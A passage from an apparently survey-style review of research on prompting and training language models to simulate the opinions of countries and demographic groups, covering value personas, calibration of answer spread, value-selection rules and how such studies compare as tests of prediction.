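Value personas had the lowest average error in every country. Overall, their error was 22% lower than that of demographic personas and 30% lower than that of the country prompt. On a ten-point scale, this means missing a country's average by about 1.0 points, compared with 1.2 for demographic personas and 1.4 for the country prompt. An error of 1.0 points is still roughly ten times the sampling error expected in a survey of 1,200 people.

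The result hardly depends on the model. Value personas had the lowest error, or tied for it, in 108 of the 120 combinations of model and country. Five of the twelve exceptions came from one model, Qwen3.5-9B.

The gains were larger for countries that models usually predict badly. Compared with demographic personas, value descriptions reduced the error by 0.054 for Ghana but by only 0.014 for the United Kingdom, which cut the gap in error between the two countries from 0.075 to 0.035. For Ghana, adding demographic attributes had not improved on the country prompt.

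GPT-5.4 shows the same pattern more strongly. Its average error fell from 0.116 with demographic personas to 0.098 with value personas, but about four fifths of this gain came from Taiwan, Ghana and Jordan, and there was no improvement for the United Kingdom or Japan. So value descriptions may add little when a strong model has already learned a lot about a country. The average gain in the table is probably also larger than for a random set of countries, since nine of the ten have unusual values.

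The country prompt is a weaker baseline than it could have been. Abels and colleagues used it to ask how a typical person would answer, but earlier studies found that some models do better when asked for a forecast. Chen and colleagues also found that models reproduce a group's answers markedly better when they estimate the whole distribution than when they pick one answer. Abels and colleagues read the probabilities from the model's output instead of asking the model to estimate how a population would split. Some of the value descriptions' advantage over the country prompt may therefore come from how they phrased the request.

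### Raw answers, nationality and single items

Abels and colleagues varied the personas to find out what made them work. First, they gave the model the respondents' survey answers as examples instead of turning them into sentences. The examples worked substantially worse than the sentences, although they contained the same information.

Sorensen and colleagues found the opposite for value profiles on most datasets, probably because a short profile omits some of the information in the ratings, while a persona here has a separate sentence for each answer. They had also trained their decoder to use raw ratings, which the models here were not trained to do.

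Removing nationality from the prompt hurt demographic personas and personas based on raw answers a lot, but value personas only a little. A demographic persona therefore relies heavily on the country's name, and a value persona's ten sentences supply much of the same information. This is somewhat surprising, because eight of the 35 questions are about confidence in institutions such as the police and the courts. The answers presumably depend partly on how those institutions behave, which none of the ten sentences describes.

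The researchers also measured each item's contribution with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an item to each possible set of the other items. Every item reduced the error on average, but not in every country. The postmaterialist index, which records whether people put free speech and a say in government ahead of order and stable prices, clearly improved predictions for Japan and Sweden but worsened them for Colombia and Puerto Rico. Choosing the best items for a country would therefore require some of its people's answers to other questions.

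### How new the test questions were

The sentences and the test questions come from the same survey, and often from the same part of it. One of the ten map items is about how important God is in a person's life, and the test has questions on how important religion is, how often the person attends services and whether they are religious. The map items also cover happiness and whether abortion is justifiable, while the test covers life satisfaction and whether divorce and suicide are justifiable.

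Value personas beat the country prompt on most of the questions, so these close pairs do not explain the whole gain. But Abels and colleagues do not report how much smaller the gain was for questions not closely related to any of the ten, such as whether the government or private business should own more of industry.

The personas were based on values that respondents reported in the same interview as the answers the model had to predict. If the Ghanaian sample were unusually religious, both the personas and the correct answers would reflect this. A forecaster who used last year's values to predict a new sample's answers would not have this advantage.

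The method can't predict a population's answers unless someone has surveyed its values. It is most useful when researchers have such a survey and want to ask a question it left out. The survey might not have to be large, because the error fell quickly over the first few personas and then leveled off.

Abels and colleagues compared the method only with other prompts. A simpler alternative would be a regression, fitted to other countries' survey results, that predicts a question's average from a country's values. Unlike a language model, the regression would need data on the new question, but comparing the two would show how much of the success depends on the language model. They note that the map's values may be especially easy for models to use because so much has been written about them. They have not tested the method on other questionnaires, open-ended answers or behavior.

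### Why simulated populations agree too much

A simulated country can have the right average answer but too little disagreement. Abels and colleagues measure disagreement as the variance of the answers divided by the largest variance possible on the scale. This is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when half the population is at each end. By this measure, value personas disagreed with each other more than respondents simulated with the country prompt did, but much less than real people.

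The variance of a simulated population has two parts:

Var(r) = average of Var(r | π) + variance of E(r | π)

The first part is the model's uncertainty about how each persona π would answer, and the second is how much the expected answer, E(r | π), differs between personas. A country prompt produces one forecast for everybody, so the second part is zero and all disagreement comes from the model's uncertainty. Value personas supply some of the second part, but ten answers do not capture everything that divides people. If the model also produces too certain a forecast for each persona, the total stays too low.

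Training contributes to this overconfidence. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) describes a "consensus collapse", in which training models to be helpful assistants narrows the range of their answers. Further training on survey data narrowed the range again, and the best model trained this way kept only half the spread of human answers.

Demographic personas do not reliably make a model's answers more varied. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a model told to answer as a liberal gave the same response every time on 17 of 193 questions, compared with 10 without a persona. Giving the model people's other survey answers seems to help more. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), simulated respondents given these answers produced more varied combinations of responses than those given only demographics on all four scales of attitudes to retirement.

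### Widening the spread without moving the average

The usual way to make a model's answers more varied is to raise the temperature T, which replaces each probability pₖ with one proportional to pₖ^(1/T). On an ordered scale, this also pulls the average toward the middle, because it moves probability from the favored options to the others. If a country's people lean to one side, this makes the forecast worse. More randomness does not always improve the distribution either. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, sampling at temperatures up to 1.0 left two models' answers as far from people's as before.

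Abels and colleagues correct for the shift with a method called exponential tilting. If rₖ is the number of the k-th option on the scale, the calibrated probability is

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) · exp(β · rₖ)

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A positive β moves probability toward the high end of the scale, and a negative β toward the low end. A numerical search finds the β that restores the original average, so that Σ rₖqₖ = Σ rₖpₖ.

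Suppose a model gives the options on a three-point scale probabilities of 1%, 39% and 60%, for an average of 2.59. With T set to 3, the calculation looks like this:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 1% | 39% | 60% | 2.59 | 0.26 |
| After raising the temperature | 12% | 41% | 47% | 2.35 | 0.47 |
| After tilting, with β = 0.59 | 5% | 31% | 64% | 2.59 | 0.34 |

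Raising the temperature alone increases the variance most but lowers the average by 0.24. Tilting restores the average and keeps part of the added variance. The largest possible variance on this scale is 1, so the forecast's disagreement score rises from 0.26 to 0.34.

The researchers chose T for each question by fitting it to people's answers on all the other questions. The calibrated forecasts came much closer to the real amount of disagreement. Calibration does not change the average, so the errors in the table of countries stay the same.

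The correction can flatten a forecast but cannot split it into two peaks. Suppose the model predicts that almost everyone will choose the middle option, while the population is actually split evenly between the two ends. Both distributions have an average of 2. However high T is, the calibrated forecast cannot put more than a third of the population at each end, so its variance is at most 0.67, while the population's is 1. A realistic split would have to come from personas that disagree with each other.

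Matching the spread of answers to each question also does not ensure that answers to different questions are related as real people's are. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) includes a simple simulation that uses no language model and draws each answer at random from the real distribution for a political party's supporters. Its answers on different subjects were only about half as closely connected as people's. Such a simulated population would mislead anyone who wanted to know, for example, whether people who distrust the courts also favor a strong leader.

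### Country labels, value scores and training in PLURAL

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) took value information from one questionnaire and tested it on another. They compared three ways of adapting a model to a country: naming the country, stating its scores on nine cultural dimensions, and training the model on examples derived from its people's survey answers. Training worked best by a wide margin.

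The training data come from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. Agarwal and colleagues kept 41 of its 59 question groups, those about how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing. They dropped questions about personal practices and about how things are, such as whether elections are fair. They would therefore keep Aldmoor's sense of duty but drop Brackwater's belief about its care homes.

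Language models turned the answers of 100 people from each of 20 countries into requests for advice, each with a preferred reply that fits the person's values and another that does not. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the preferred reply advises against it. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B for each of five countries to make the preferred replies more likely and the others less likely.

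The test was Karinshak, Hu and colleagues' *LLM-GLOBE* (2024), a benchmark of 900 open-ended dilemmas. One dilemma is whether to give employees equal bonuses or reward merit. The benchmark builds on GLOBE, a study of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies that scored each society on nine dimensions, including power distance, assertiveness and gender egalitarianism. Another model rates each reply from 1 to 7, and the error is the average distance between the tested model's nine scores and the country's.

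Naming the country reduced the error by 1.4% to 6.3%, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. Training reduced it by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India, and all five reductions were significant. Stating the nine scores gave inconsistent results and often did no better than leaving the model unchanged.

The failure of the nine scores is surprising because they were the correct answers to the test. But the prompt only described the user as coming from the country and told the model that it could use the scores. It did not ask the model to answer as people there would. Wedgwood and colleagues found that describing the user in this way had the least effect on three of four models. A number such as 5.2 for power distance is also hard to apply to a single dilemma. Together with the poor results for raw answers in Abels and colleagues' study, this failure suggests that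 models use values better as sentences or examples than as numbers.

Training on real survey answers also worked better than training on invented personas. For India, training on 5,000 examples from real respondents reduced the error by 18.1%, while training on a similar number built from invented personas that mentioned India reduced it by 7.0%.

Much of the improvement may nevertheless not be specific to any country. The error for India fell from 1.304 to 0.943. But the five trained models differed from one another by only 0.089 on average, about 18% of the 0.494 difference between the countries' real scores. If the models trained for the other four countries differed from the Indian one by about 0.09, their error for India would be at most about 1.03, still far below 1.304, and most of the gain for India would come from a change that all five models share. Scoring each model against the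 other countries would show how large this shared part is.

The researchers also showed 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan pairs of replies, one from the trained model and one from the untrained model, and asked which was more typical of their country's values. Participants chose the trained model's reply with a probability of 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant. The researchers used the dilemmas where the two models' scores differed most, which makes a preference easier to detect. The comparison did not include the prompts with a country label or the nine scores.

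Training moved the models closer to the countries' values on seven of the nine dimensions. It made almost no difference to the match on gender egalitarianism and slightly worsened the match on humane orientation, which covers generosity and kindness. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that safety training may limit changes on gender, because matching some countries would require the model to endorse unequal rights to work. A model can therefore have accurate information about a country's values and still not express them in its advice.

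## Selecting and weighting the values a question raises

A full value profile covers much more than any one question requires. How much an Aldmoor resident values adventure hardly affects what she thinks of care homes, and most of the nine scores in the PLURAL study were barely relevant to how to share out a bonus. Models often fail to ignore the irrelevant values, which may be one reason long descriptions of people help less than one might expect.

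### Finding one statement among 200

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with reward models, which score replies and so determine what kind of reply a language model learns to give. Two purpose-built reward models and four general models used in the same role, including GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to choose which of two replies better fitted a particular user.

Each user profile contained about 200 statements based on a real World Values Survey respondent's answers, plus four invented style preferences, such as for short or long replies. GPT-4o wrote pairs of replies to 24 prompts, and the two replies in each pair leaned opposite ways on one survey statement. One prompt, for example, concerned religious belief, and the profile included the statement "God is not important in my life". Combining 18 sets of values with 16 sets of style preferences gave 165,888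 comparisons.

Even the best model chose correctly less than 75% of the time with the full profile, but accuracy rose above 99% with only the relevant statements. The higher figure is partly a result of how the pairs were selected, because the researchers had kept only those that GPT-4.1 judged correctly from the relevant statements alone. But the full profile also contained those statements, so the models had the information they needed and often failed to use it correctly. A similar difficulty may help explain why GPT-4o made so little use of 200 stated beliefs in Jiang and colleagues' study.

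Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy at judging by values by five or six points. In the religion example, the model picked the reply that affirmed faith when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it found the statement about God and picked the other reply. Reasoning did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama-3.1-8B.

Profile length is one problem, and a bias toward style is another. When one reply had the user's preferred style and the other had the preferred values, the models chose the reply with the preferred style 33 points more often, unless the prompt specified which mattered more. This bias persisted when Ghate and colleagues cut the profile to four statements about values and four about style.

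*VALUEFLOW*, which measures how strongly a model's answers express a value, gives another reason to leave out irrelevant values. Telling a model to hold a value changed its answers about as much on unrelated questions as on related ones, so models seem to apply whatever values they are given. When a prompt listed five values of varying importance, the most important one largely determined the answer. A long list therefore risks introducing irrelevant values and losing the differences among the relevant ones.

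### Priority times relevance

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) select the relevant values before the model writes its reply. Their profiles come from a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans who completed a 57-item questionnaire. The questionnaire is based on a later version of Schwartz's theory that has 19 values and, for example, divides power into dominance over people and control of resources. Each item describes a person, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them. The researchers adjusted each respondent's scores so that zero means average importance for that respondent. Otherwise, people who rate everything highly would seem to prioritize everything.

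They tested 152 of these profiles, eight for each value that could be a person's top priority, and chose them to be as different from one another as possible. Unusual combinations of values therefore count for more in the results than they would in a random sample.

Language models wrote 1,501 dilemmas that each set two values against each other. The researchers used most of them for training and held out 132 for the final test. Such conflicts also occur occasionally in real chatbot conversations. Of 10,000 opening requests from a public collection, 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of those involved a conflict between values.

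For each dilemma, the method goes through these steps:

1. A language model rates the relevance of each of the 19 values as 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. The system multiplies each rating by the user's priority for that value.
3. It puts the two values with the highest results in the prompt, with definitions, and tells the model to follow them.
4. It also lists up to two relevant values that matter less to the user than average, and tells the model to give them lower priority.

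Write u(v) for the user's priority for value v and r(v) for its relevance. The score is then

s(v) = u(v) · r(v)

In one of the dilemmas, someone can take a funded six-month residency away from home to produce a series on street vendors. But three older neighbors rely on them for medication deliveries, and their sister needs help with newborn twins. One user in the study gives high priority to achievement, self-direction and control of resources, moderate priority to dependability and about average priority to caring. With invented scores that fit this description, the calculation looks like this:

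| Value | User's priority | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1.5 | 1 | 1.50 |
| Self-direction | 1.2 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Dependability | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Control of resources | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Caring | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Security of society | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.40 |

The system selects achievement and self-direction, as it did for the real user. It omits control of resources, despite its high priority, because the dilemma is only partly about money. The prompt also lists the security of society as something this user cares less about.

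With no information about the user, Llama-3.1-8B advised staying at home. With the two selected values, it advised taking the residency. With the full profile, it gave the same advice but also discussed "face-to-face relationships", apparently because it misread "face", Schwartz's term for protecting one's public image.

Kaleido's formula also weights values by relevance, but it includes valence and uses no information about the user. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's rule includes the user's priorities but not valence, so the model has to infer that achievement favors the residency. The rule also gives an irrelevant value a score of zero, which is higher than the score of any relevant value the user ranks below average. If the user cares little about most of the values a dilemma raises, the rule as written could therefore select an irrelevant one.

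### How closely the replies matched the profiles

To score a reply, GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly it expressed each value, from 1 to 6. Poole and Jahanbakhsh then compared the order of these ratings with the order of the user's priorities, using only the values relevant to the dilemma. Their measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 when the orders are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. If d is the difference between a value's two ranks, and none of the n values are tied, it is

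ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose the user ranks four values in the order achievement, self-direction, dependability, caring. A reply that swaps the first two scores 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. A reply that puts caring first, followed by dependability, achievement and self-direction, scores −0.8.

These are the average correlations for three models:

| Information or method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
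|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.131 | 0.096 | 0.064 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| Full profile | 0.292 | 0.399 | 0.214 |
| Selected values | 0.372 | 0.541 | 0.354 |
| Selected values and activation steering | 0.478 | 0.543 | not tested |
| Selected values and preference training | 0.522 | 0.593 | not tested |

All three models matched users' priorities better with a few selected values than with the full profile, but the benefit depended heavily on also naming the values to rank lower. When the researchers removed that part of the prompt in a separate run, Llama's correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, so two well-chosen values alone worked about as well as the full profile of 19. Naming the lower-priority values makes sense as a source of the benefit because the measure also depends on how those values are ordered.

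The last two rows of the table add methods that act on the model itself. For preference training, the researchers collected about 137 pairs of replies per value, with one reply strongly expressing the value and the other not. They trained a small set of additional weights for each value to make the first kind of reply more likely, then combined the weights for the two selected values. This requires 19 sets of weights but no separate training for each user.

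The researchers used activation steering, which does not change the model's weights. They found a direction for each value by comparing the model's internal states on pairs of similar replies, then shifted the model's states in the two selected directions while it was writing.

Without the selected values in the prompt, training gave Llama a correlation of 0.377 and steering 0.336, so neither did much better than the prompt alone. Combining either method with the prompt worked better but lowered the quality of reasoning somewhat. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o rated the logic of the replies at 4.0 with no information about the user, 3.4 with selected values and training, and 3.2 with selected values and steering. Human raters saw a smaller decline for the trained model, from 4.1 to 3.9, so part of the drop may reflect GPT-4o's bias against certain values.

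### What readers noticed

Another 51 people rated the values expressed in replies written either with the selected values or with no information about the user. Including the selected values raised ratings of the targeted values from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale and hardly changed ratings of other values.

This is a small difference for a prompt that nearly tripled Llama's rank correlation. Both results can be true because rank correlation ignores the size of differences, so a slight change in emphasis can reorder values that a reply expresses about equally. The correlations in the table may therefore suggest a bigger change than a reader would notice. People's ratings also correlated only moderately with GPT-4o-mini's (0.48). Readers did not rate the values in the trained model's replies, where the difference might have been easier to see.

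The match was worst for users who care most about power and achievement. With selected values and training, Llama's correlation was 0.41 for users who put dominance first and 0.43 for those who put achievement first, compared with 0.61 for those who put nature first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that the model expresses self-interested values less easily because it leans toward caring and cautious advice by default.

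The baseline correlations support this explanation. Without information about the user, the correlation was −0.04 for the dominance group and 0.24 for the nature group. With it, the correlation rose by 0.45 for dominance and 0.37 for nature, so the model did respond to instructions about dominance but started from a lower correlation. The correlation for achievement rose by only 0.32, which suggests that the model was also harder to steer on achievement.

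Models also differ in how far a prompt can move them from their defaults. In one test from *VALUEFLOW*, the prompt described a person who strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them, then asked whether to donate to charity or buy a luxury. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose to keep the money, Phi-4 proposed splitting it, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to play the role. The same correct profile can therefore produce quite different answers from different models, particularly when a model treats the person's priorities as objectionable.

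### Expressing values and predicting judgments

Poole and Jahanbakhsh test whether a reply expresses the user's values, and they say they are not trying to predict users' choices. None of the people with the 152 profiles told them whether they would take the residency, so the study has no human judgments to check a prediction against. The prompt is drawn from the user's profile, and the reply is scored against that same profile.

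This makes the demographic baseline very weak. Its prompt gave the user's age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity, but the researchers scored the reply on values the prompt never mentioned. To do well, Llama would have had to guess a person's questionnaire results from those four labels. The correlation of 0.133 shows that it didn't, but the labels might still predict what people would choose. A model could predict every choice correctly and still score badly here if its replies gave reasons that the user ranks low.

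The same value can also support opposite decisions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separates the decision an adviser recommends from the values it cites. One of its dilemmas is whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Someone who cares most about family might turn the promotion down to be present, or take it because the extra money would support the children. A score based on values could not tell these two choices apart.

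The researchers wrote four replies to each of eight dilemmas, pairing each of two decisions with each of two competing values. Human annotators had to identify the intended decision and value at least 85% of the time, which confirmed that readers could tell the decision from the value. The researchers then used a questionnaire to find which of the two values each of 121 participants ranked higher, and assumed that this value favored a particular decision.

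When participants chose which AI adviser to ask about a dilemma, 40% of the time they chose one that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. They chose it about eight percentage points more often than an adviser that matched both their values and the assumed decision. They may have wanted a different perspective from someone with similar values. But "opposite" means opposite to the decision the questionnaire implied, so some participants may have chosen this adviser because it recommended what they would actually do. Park and colleagues note that a value can motivate different actions, and they did not use the questionnaire to predict participants' responses.

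Identifying the values a dilemma raises is also harder than the selection rule implies. Park and colleagues asked two language models to match each of 200 everyday dilemmas to a pair of opposing Schwartz values. Only 18 dilemmas met all their conditions, which included a close fit, agreement on the exact pair and room for reasonable disagreement. Most everyday dilemmas apparently do not reduce cleanly to a conflict between two values.

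The selection rule also assumes that people's general priorities carry over to a particular situation once irrelevant values are removed. Yao and colleagues found that general priorities hardly carried over in the four Asian countries they studied. If this also holds for Americans, the rule may often select values that the person would not have put first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge a related limitation, which is that their relevance ratings are the same for everyone, although people may disagree about which values a dilemma raises.

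A direct test would be to ask the people behind the profiles what they would do in each dilemma. Researchers could then compare how well a model predicts those choices from demographics, from the full profile and from the selected values.

### Measuring the strength of a value

*VALUEFLOW* includes a test of prediction, using the survey answers of American demographic groups. It depends on a method for scoring how strongly a text supports or opposes a value. The researchers applied this method to 32 items from four frameworks: Schwartz's values, moral foundations, Ross's duties, and types of rights, such as civil and economic.

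Asking a language model for a score directly gave unstable results. When several models rated the same text from −10 to 10, they disagreed about whether it supported or opposed the value 48% of the time. Comparisons between texts were more consistent, so the researchers collected about 10,000 texts for each value and had models judge which of two texts supported it more. They then estimated the strength θ of each text by assuming that text i beats text j with probability

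P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

Two equally strong texts each win half the time. If one is stronger by 1 on this scale, it wins 73% of the time. The estimation finds the strengths that best fit all the comparisons together, then converts them to the scale from −10 to 10. To score a new text, a model ranks it among five texts of known strength, then repeats this with other sets.

Disagreement about direction fell to 29%, which is still high. In a separate check, people comparing pairs of texts agreed with the resulting order 85% of the time. Scores for different values are not comparable, so a text that scores 6 for honesty and 4 for justice does not necessarily support honesty more.

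### Value profiles for demographic groups

The researchers used this scale to build profiles of 22 groups in OpinionQA from 5% of the data. Suppose a question asks whether the government should spend more on poor people, and 70% of a group say yes and 30% say no. If "yes" scores 6 for benevolence and "no" scores −4, the group's average is 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4, or 3.0. The system multiplies this average by the answers' relevance to benevolence. If the relevance is 0.5, the question contributes 1.5. The system then averages these contributions over many questions and rescales them to produce the group's profile.

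Relevance here determines how much each past answer counts when building the profile. Unlike in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's rule, it does not select values for each new question.

The models then had to predict each group's most common answers in the rest of the data. With only the group's label in the prompt, average accuracy was 56.6% for Qwen3-32B, 51.2% for Phi-4 and 56.8% for GLM-4-32B. The table shows how many percentage points the models gained or lost with a value profile, compared with that label prompt:

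| Groups defined by | Qwen3-32B | Phi-4 | GLM-4-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | +3.0 | −3.1 | −3.8 |
| Education | +2.5 | −1.3 | −2.6 |
| Income | +4.3 | −2.8 | +0.6 |
| Ideology | +0.2 | +0.8 | −1.1 |
| Party | +1.3 | +2.8 | −0.9 |
| Race | +3.5 | +9.7 | +11.5 |
| Religion | +2.2 | +12.9 | +1.1 |
| Sex | +3.1 | +1.7 | +7.2 |
| All groups | +2.5 | +4.5 | +2.3 |

Profiles improved average accuracy for all three models, and for Qwen they helped with every kind of group. The three largest gains were for Phi-4 on race and religion and for GLM on race. In these cases, accuracy with the label had been below 50%, and profiles raised it to between 52% and 60%, in line with the other groups. As in Abels and colleagues' study of countries, value descriptions helped most where the label had worked badly.

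They made little difference for groups defined by ideology or party, with changes between −1.1 and +2.8 points. This fits the earlier finding that political ideology, which summarizes people's values, was the most informative label in OpinionQA.

The profiles also contained information from the group's own survey answers, and the label prompt did not. Testing a prompt that showed the model some of those answers directly would help separate the benefit of having the answers from the benefit of turning them into values.

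## How the cases compare as tests of prediction

Some of these studies found large gains from values and others found almost none. Part of the reason is that they differ in how much they tell the model, where the values come from and what they keep back for testing:

| Study | What the model receives | Source of the values | What it predicts | What is new in the test | Labels as a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
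| Kaleido | A situation | GPT-4's guesses | A general moral verdict | Situations | No |
| Russo and colleagues | A few weighted values per answer | Inferred from forum comments | Share of commenters who accept the behavior | Dilemmas, in one of two tests | Only in the other test |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Six attributes and seven considerations | The model's guess | One person's survey answer | People and questions (no fitting) | Yes |
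| Sorensen and colleagues (value profiles) | A summary of past ratings | Inferred from the ratings | One person's rating | People, and some of the items | Yes, except on ValuePrism |
| Jiang and colleagues | 50 to 200 past answers | The people themselves | One person's survey answer | Questions on familiar topics | Yes |
| Chuang and colleagues | One stated belief | The people themselves | One person's other beliefs | Statements, related or unrelated | Yes |
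| Abels and colleagues | Ten answers as sentences | The people themselves | A country's average answer | Questions from the same survey | Yes |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Training on survey answers, or nine scores | The people themselves | A country's scores on nine dimensions | Questionnaire and type of question | Country only |
| Arif and colleagues | A country and one value | A model, to fit a known custom | The custom | Situations | Country only |
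| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | Two to four selected values | The people themselves | No judgment, only the values in a reply | Dilemmas | Yes |
| *VALUEFLOW* | A group's value scores | Inferred from 5% of the survey data | The group's most common answer | The rest of the survey data | Yes |

No single study here asks people for their values, compares those values with demographic labels, and predicts real judgments outside the original questionnaire. Poole and Jahanbakhsh do the first two but have no judgments to predict. Agarwal and colleagues test on a different questionnaire, but the only demographic label they test is the country's name.

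### Unequal information

A value profile may predict better than a demographic label because values are a better kind of information, or just because the profile contains more information. Most of these comparisons can't separate the two explanations. Jiang and colleagues compare 200 of a person's answers with at most 31 demographic facts. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* compares seven demographic attributes with the same seven plus about 175 survey answers. The success of the longer prompt shows that adding the answers helps, but not that a survey answer is more informative than a demographic attribute.

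A matched comparison would use the same people, test questions, model and instructions, and would supply the same number of facts, such as five demographic attributes or five stated values. It would also choose both sets of facts in the same way. If a researcher picks five values for their relevance to the question but always uses age, sex, education, income and region as the demographic attributes, the values have an advantage that comes from how they were chosen.

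Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, held the number of facts at five. They tested six models on American and German surveys and removed near-duplicates of the questions to be predicted. Choosing the five facts by their statistical association with the target question worked better than letting a language model choose them from the wording of the questions, so the choice of facts matters even when their number is fixed. But the facts could be of any kind, including demographics and attitudes, so the study doesn't show whether values are better than labels. The statistical method also requires people's answers to the target question, which a forecaster with a new question does not have.

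Chuang and colleagues' experiment includes another matched comparison. A related belief and an unrelated belief each add one fact, but only the related belief helped.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models need training to use demographic labels well. Its 1,052 American participants gave two-hour interviews and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The researchers trained two copies of an open model on other participants' answers. The copy given only demographics reached 62.2% accuracy on the survey, and the copy given interviews and other survey answers reached 75.2%. Claude Opus 5.5, without such training, scored 60.4% with demographics and 72.8% with the longer record. Training therefore did little for the labels, although they still gave the model much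 less information than the longer record did.

Unequal information matters less when the side with more of it fails to win. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited people who had already answered more than 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies. A model then predicted 164 of their responses, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and misinformation. These are the average results:

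| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic attributes | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

This is strong evidence that a long record does not guarantee more accurate predictions, though not strong evidence about telling people apart. It is weaker evidence about values, because most of the 500 questions came from personality tests, cognitive tests and behavioral experiments.

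The results also depend on the model. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares predictions for the same 430 people and questions. Adding a written profile and past answers to the demographics reduced the error, on a scale from 0 to 1, by more than 0.04 for Gemini but increased it by more than 0.01 for Mistral.

### Overlap between the profile and the test

A profile that describes a woman as devout nearly answers a question about how often she prays. Suppose a test has 30 questions, ten of them about religion, and the profile describes her faith in detail but not much else. With invented accuracies, the results look like this:

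| Test questions | Demographic labels | Value profile | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on religion | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| 20 on other subjects | 50% | 53% | 3 points |
| All 30 | 50% | 62% | 12 points |

The overall gain is 12 points, but it falls to 3 without the religious questions. The smaller figure is a better guide to the gain on an unfamiliar subject, though the larger one still matters to anyone who wants to ask the same people more about religion.

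If a test removed every question related to the profile, it could not detect any benefit, because a value can only help with questions it is related to. Sorting the test questions by how closely they resemble the profile and reporting the gain at each level of similarity would be more informative.

Abels and colleagues do not report how many of their 35 test questions resemble the ten items in the personas. Judging from their list of questions, roughly nine closely resemble one of the items. These include the questions on religion, life satisfaction, divorce and suicide, and two on boycotts and demonstrations, which are similar to the item on signing petitions.

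These nine questions are unlikely to explain the whole result. Value personas reduced the average error across all 35 questions by 0.030 compared with demographic personas. The error on each of the nine would have to fall by about 0.117 to produce that reduction alone, which would leave an error of only about 0.021 if they started at the average of 0.138. But if their error fell by half, they would account for about 60% of the gain, so the benefit on less closely related questions could be much smaller than 0.030.

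Park, Zou and colleagues checked for overlap more carefully. They screened all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions and dropped 27 survey questions that were too similar to an interview question. Interviews still raised accuracy from 60.4% to 69.4%. The researchers estimated that participants had stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions in their interviews, and had given a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Even if the model got every stated answer right, those answers would account for only about four of the nine points gained, assuming that the demographic baseline was as accurate on those questions as on the others.

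The researchers applied a looser rule to prompts with survey answers. They left out the question to be predicted and found no duplicates among the rest, but kept other questions on the same subject. Survey answers predicted attitudes better than interviews did, while interviews did better on subjects such as background and work. The researchers suggest that surveys may do well on attitudes because the answers in the prompt are similar to those being predicted.

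### Individual errors and group averages

Suppose four people rate moving a parent into a care home at 2, 4, 7 and 9 on a ten-point scale, and a model predicts 7, 9, 2 and 4. Every prediction is wrong by five points, but the predicted and actual averages are both 5.5.

Errors cancel like this only when some are too high and others too low. If a model rates everyone too high, the average is too high as well. Call this shared error b. Let s be the typical size of the remaining errors and n the number of people. If the remaining errors are independent of one another, then

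typical error for one person = √(b² + s²)

typical error for the average = √(b² + s²/n)

Here are two invented models, each applied to 400 people:

| Model | Shared error (b) | Remaining error (s) | Error for one person | Error for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| With values | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.06 | 0.51 |

Halving the shared error improves predictions for individuals by only 8% but cuts the error for the average almost in half. This could explain why value descriptions helped so much with national averages in Abels and colleagues' study, while long records of answers often did little for predictions about individuals in other studies. A description of Ghanaians' values could correct a model's errors about the average Ghanaian without helping it predict how individual Ghanaians differ.

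Averaging over more simulated people does not remove the error they share. Peng and colleagues found that the average prediction differed from the average human answer by about 0.35 standard deviations. They calculated that this is roughly as accurate as asking ten randomly chosen people.

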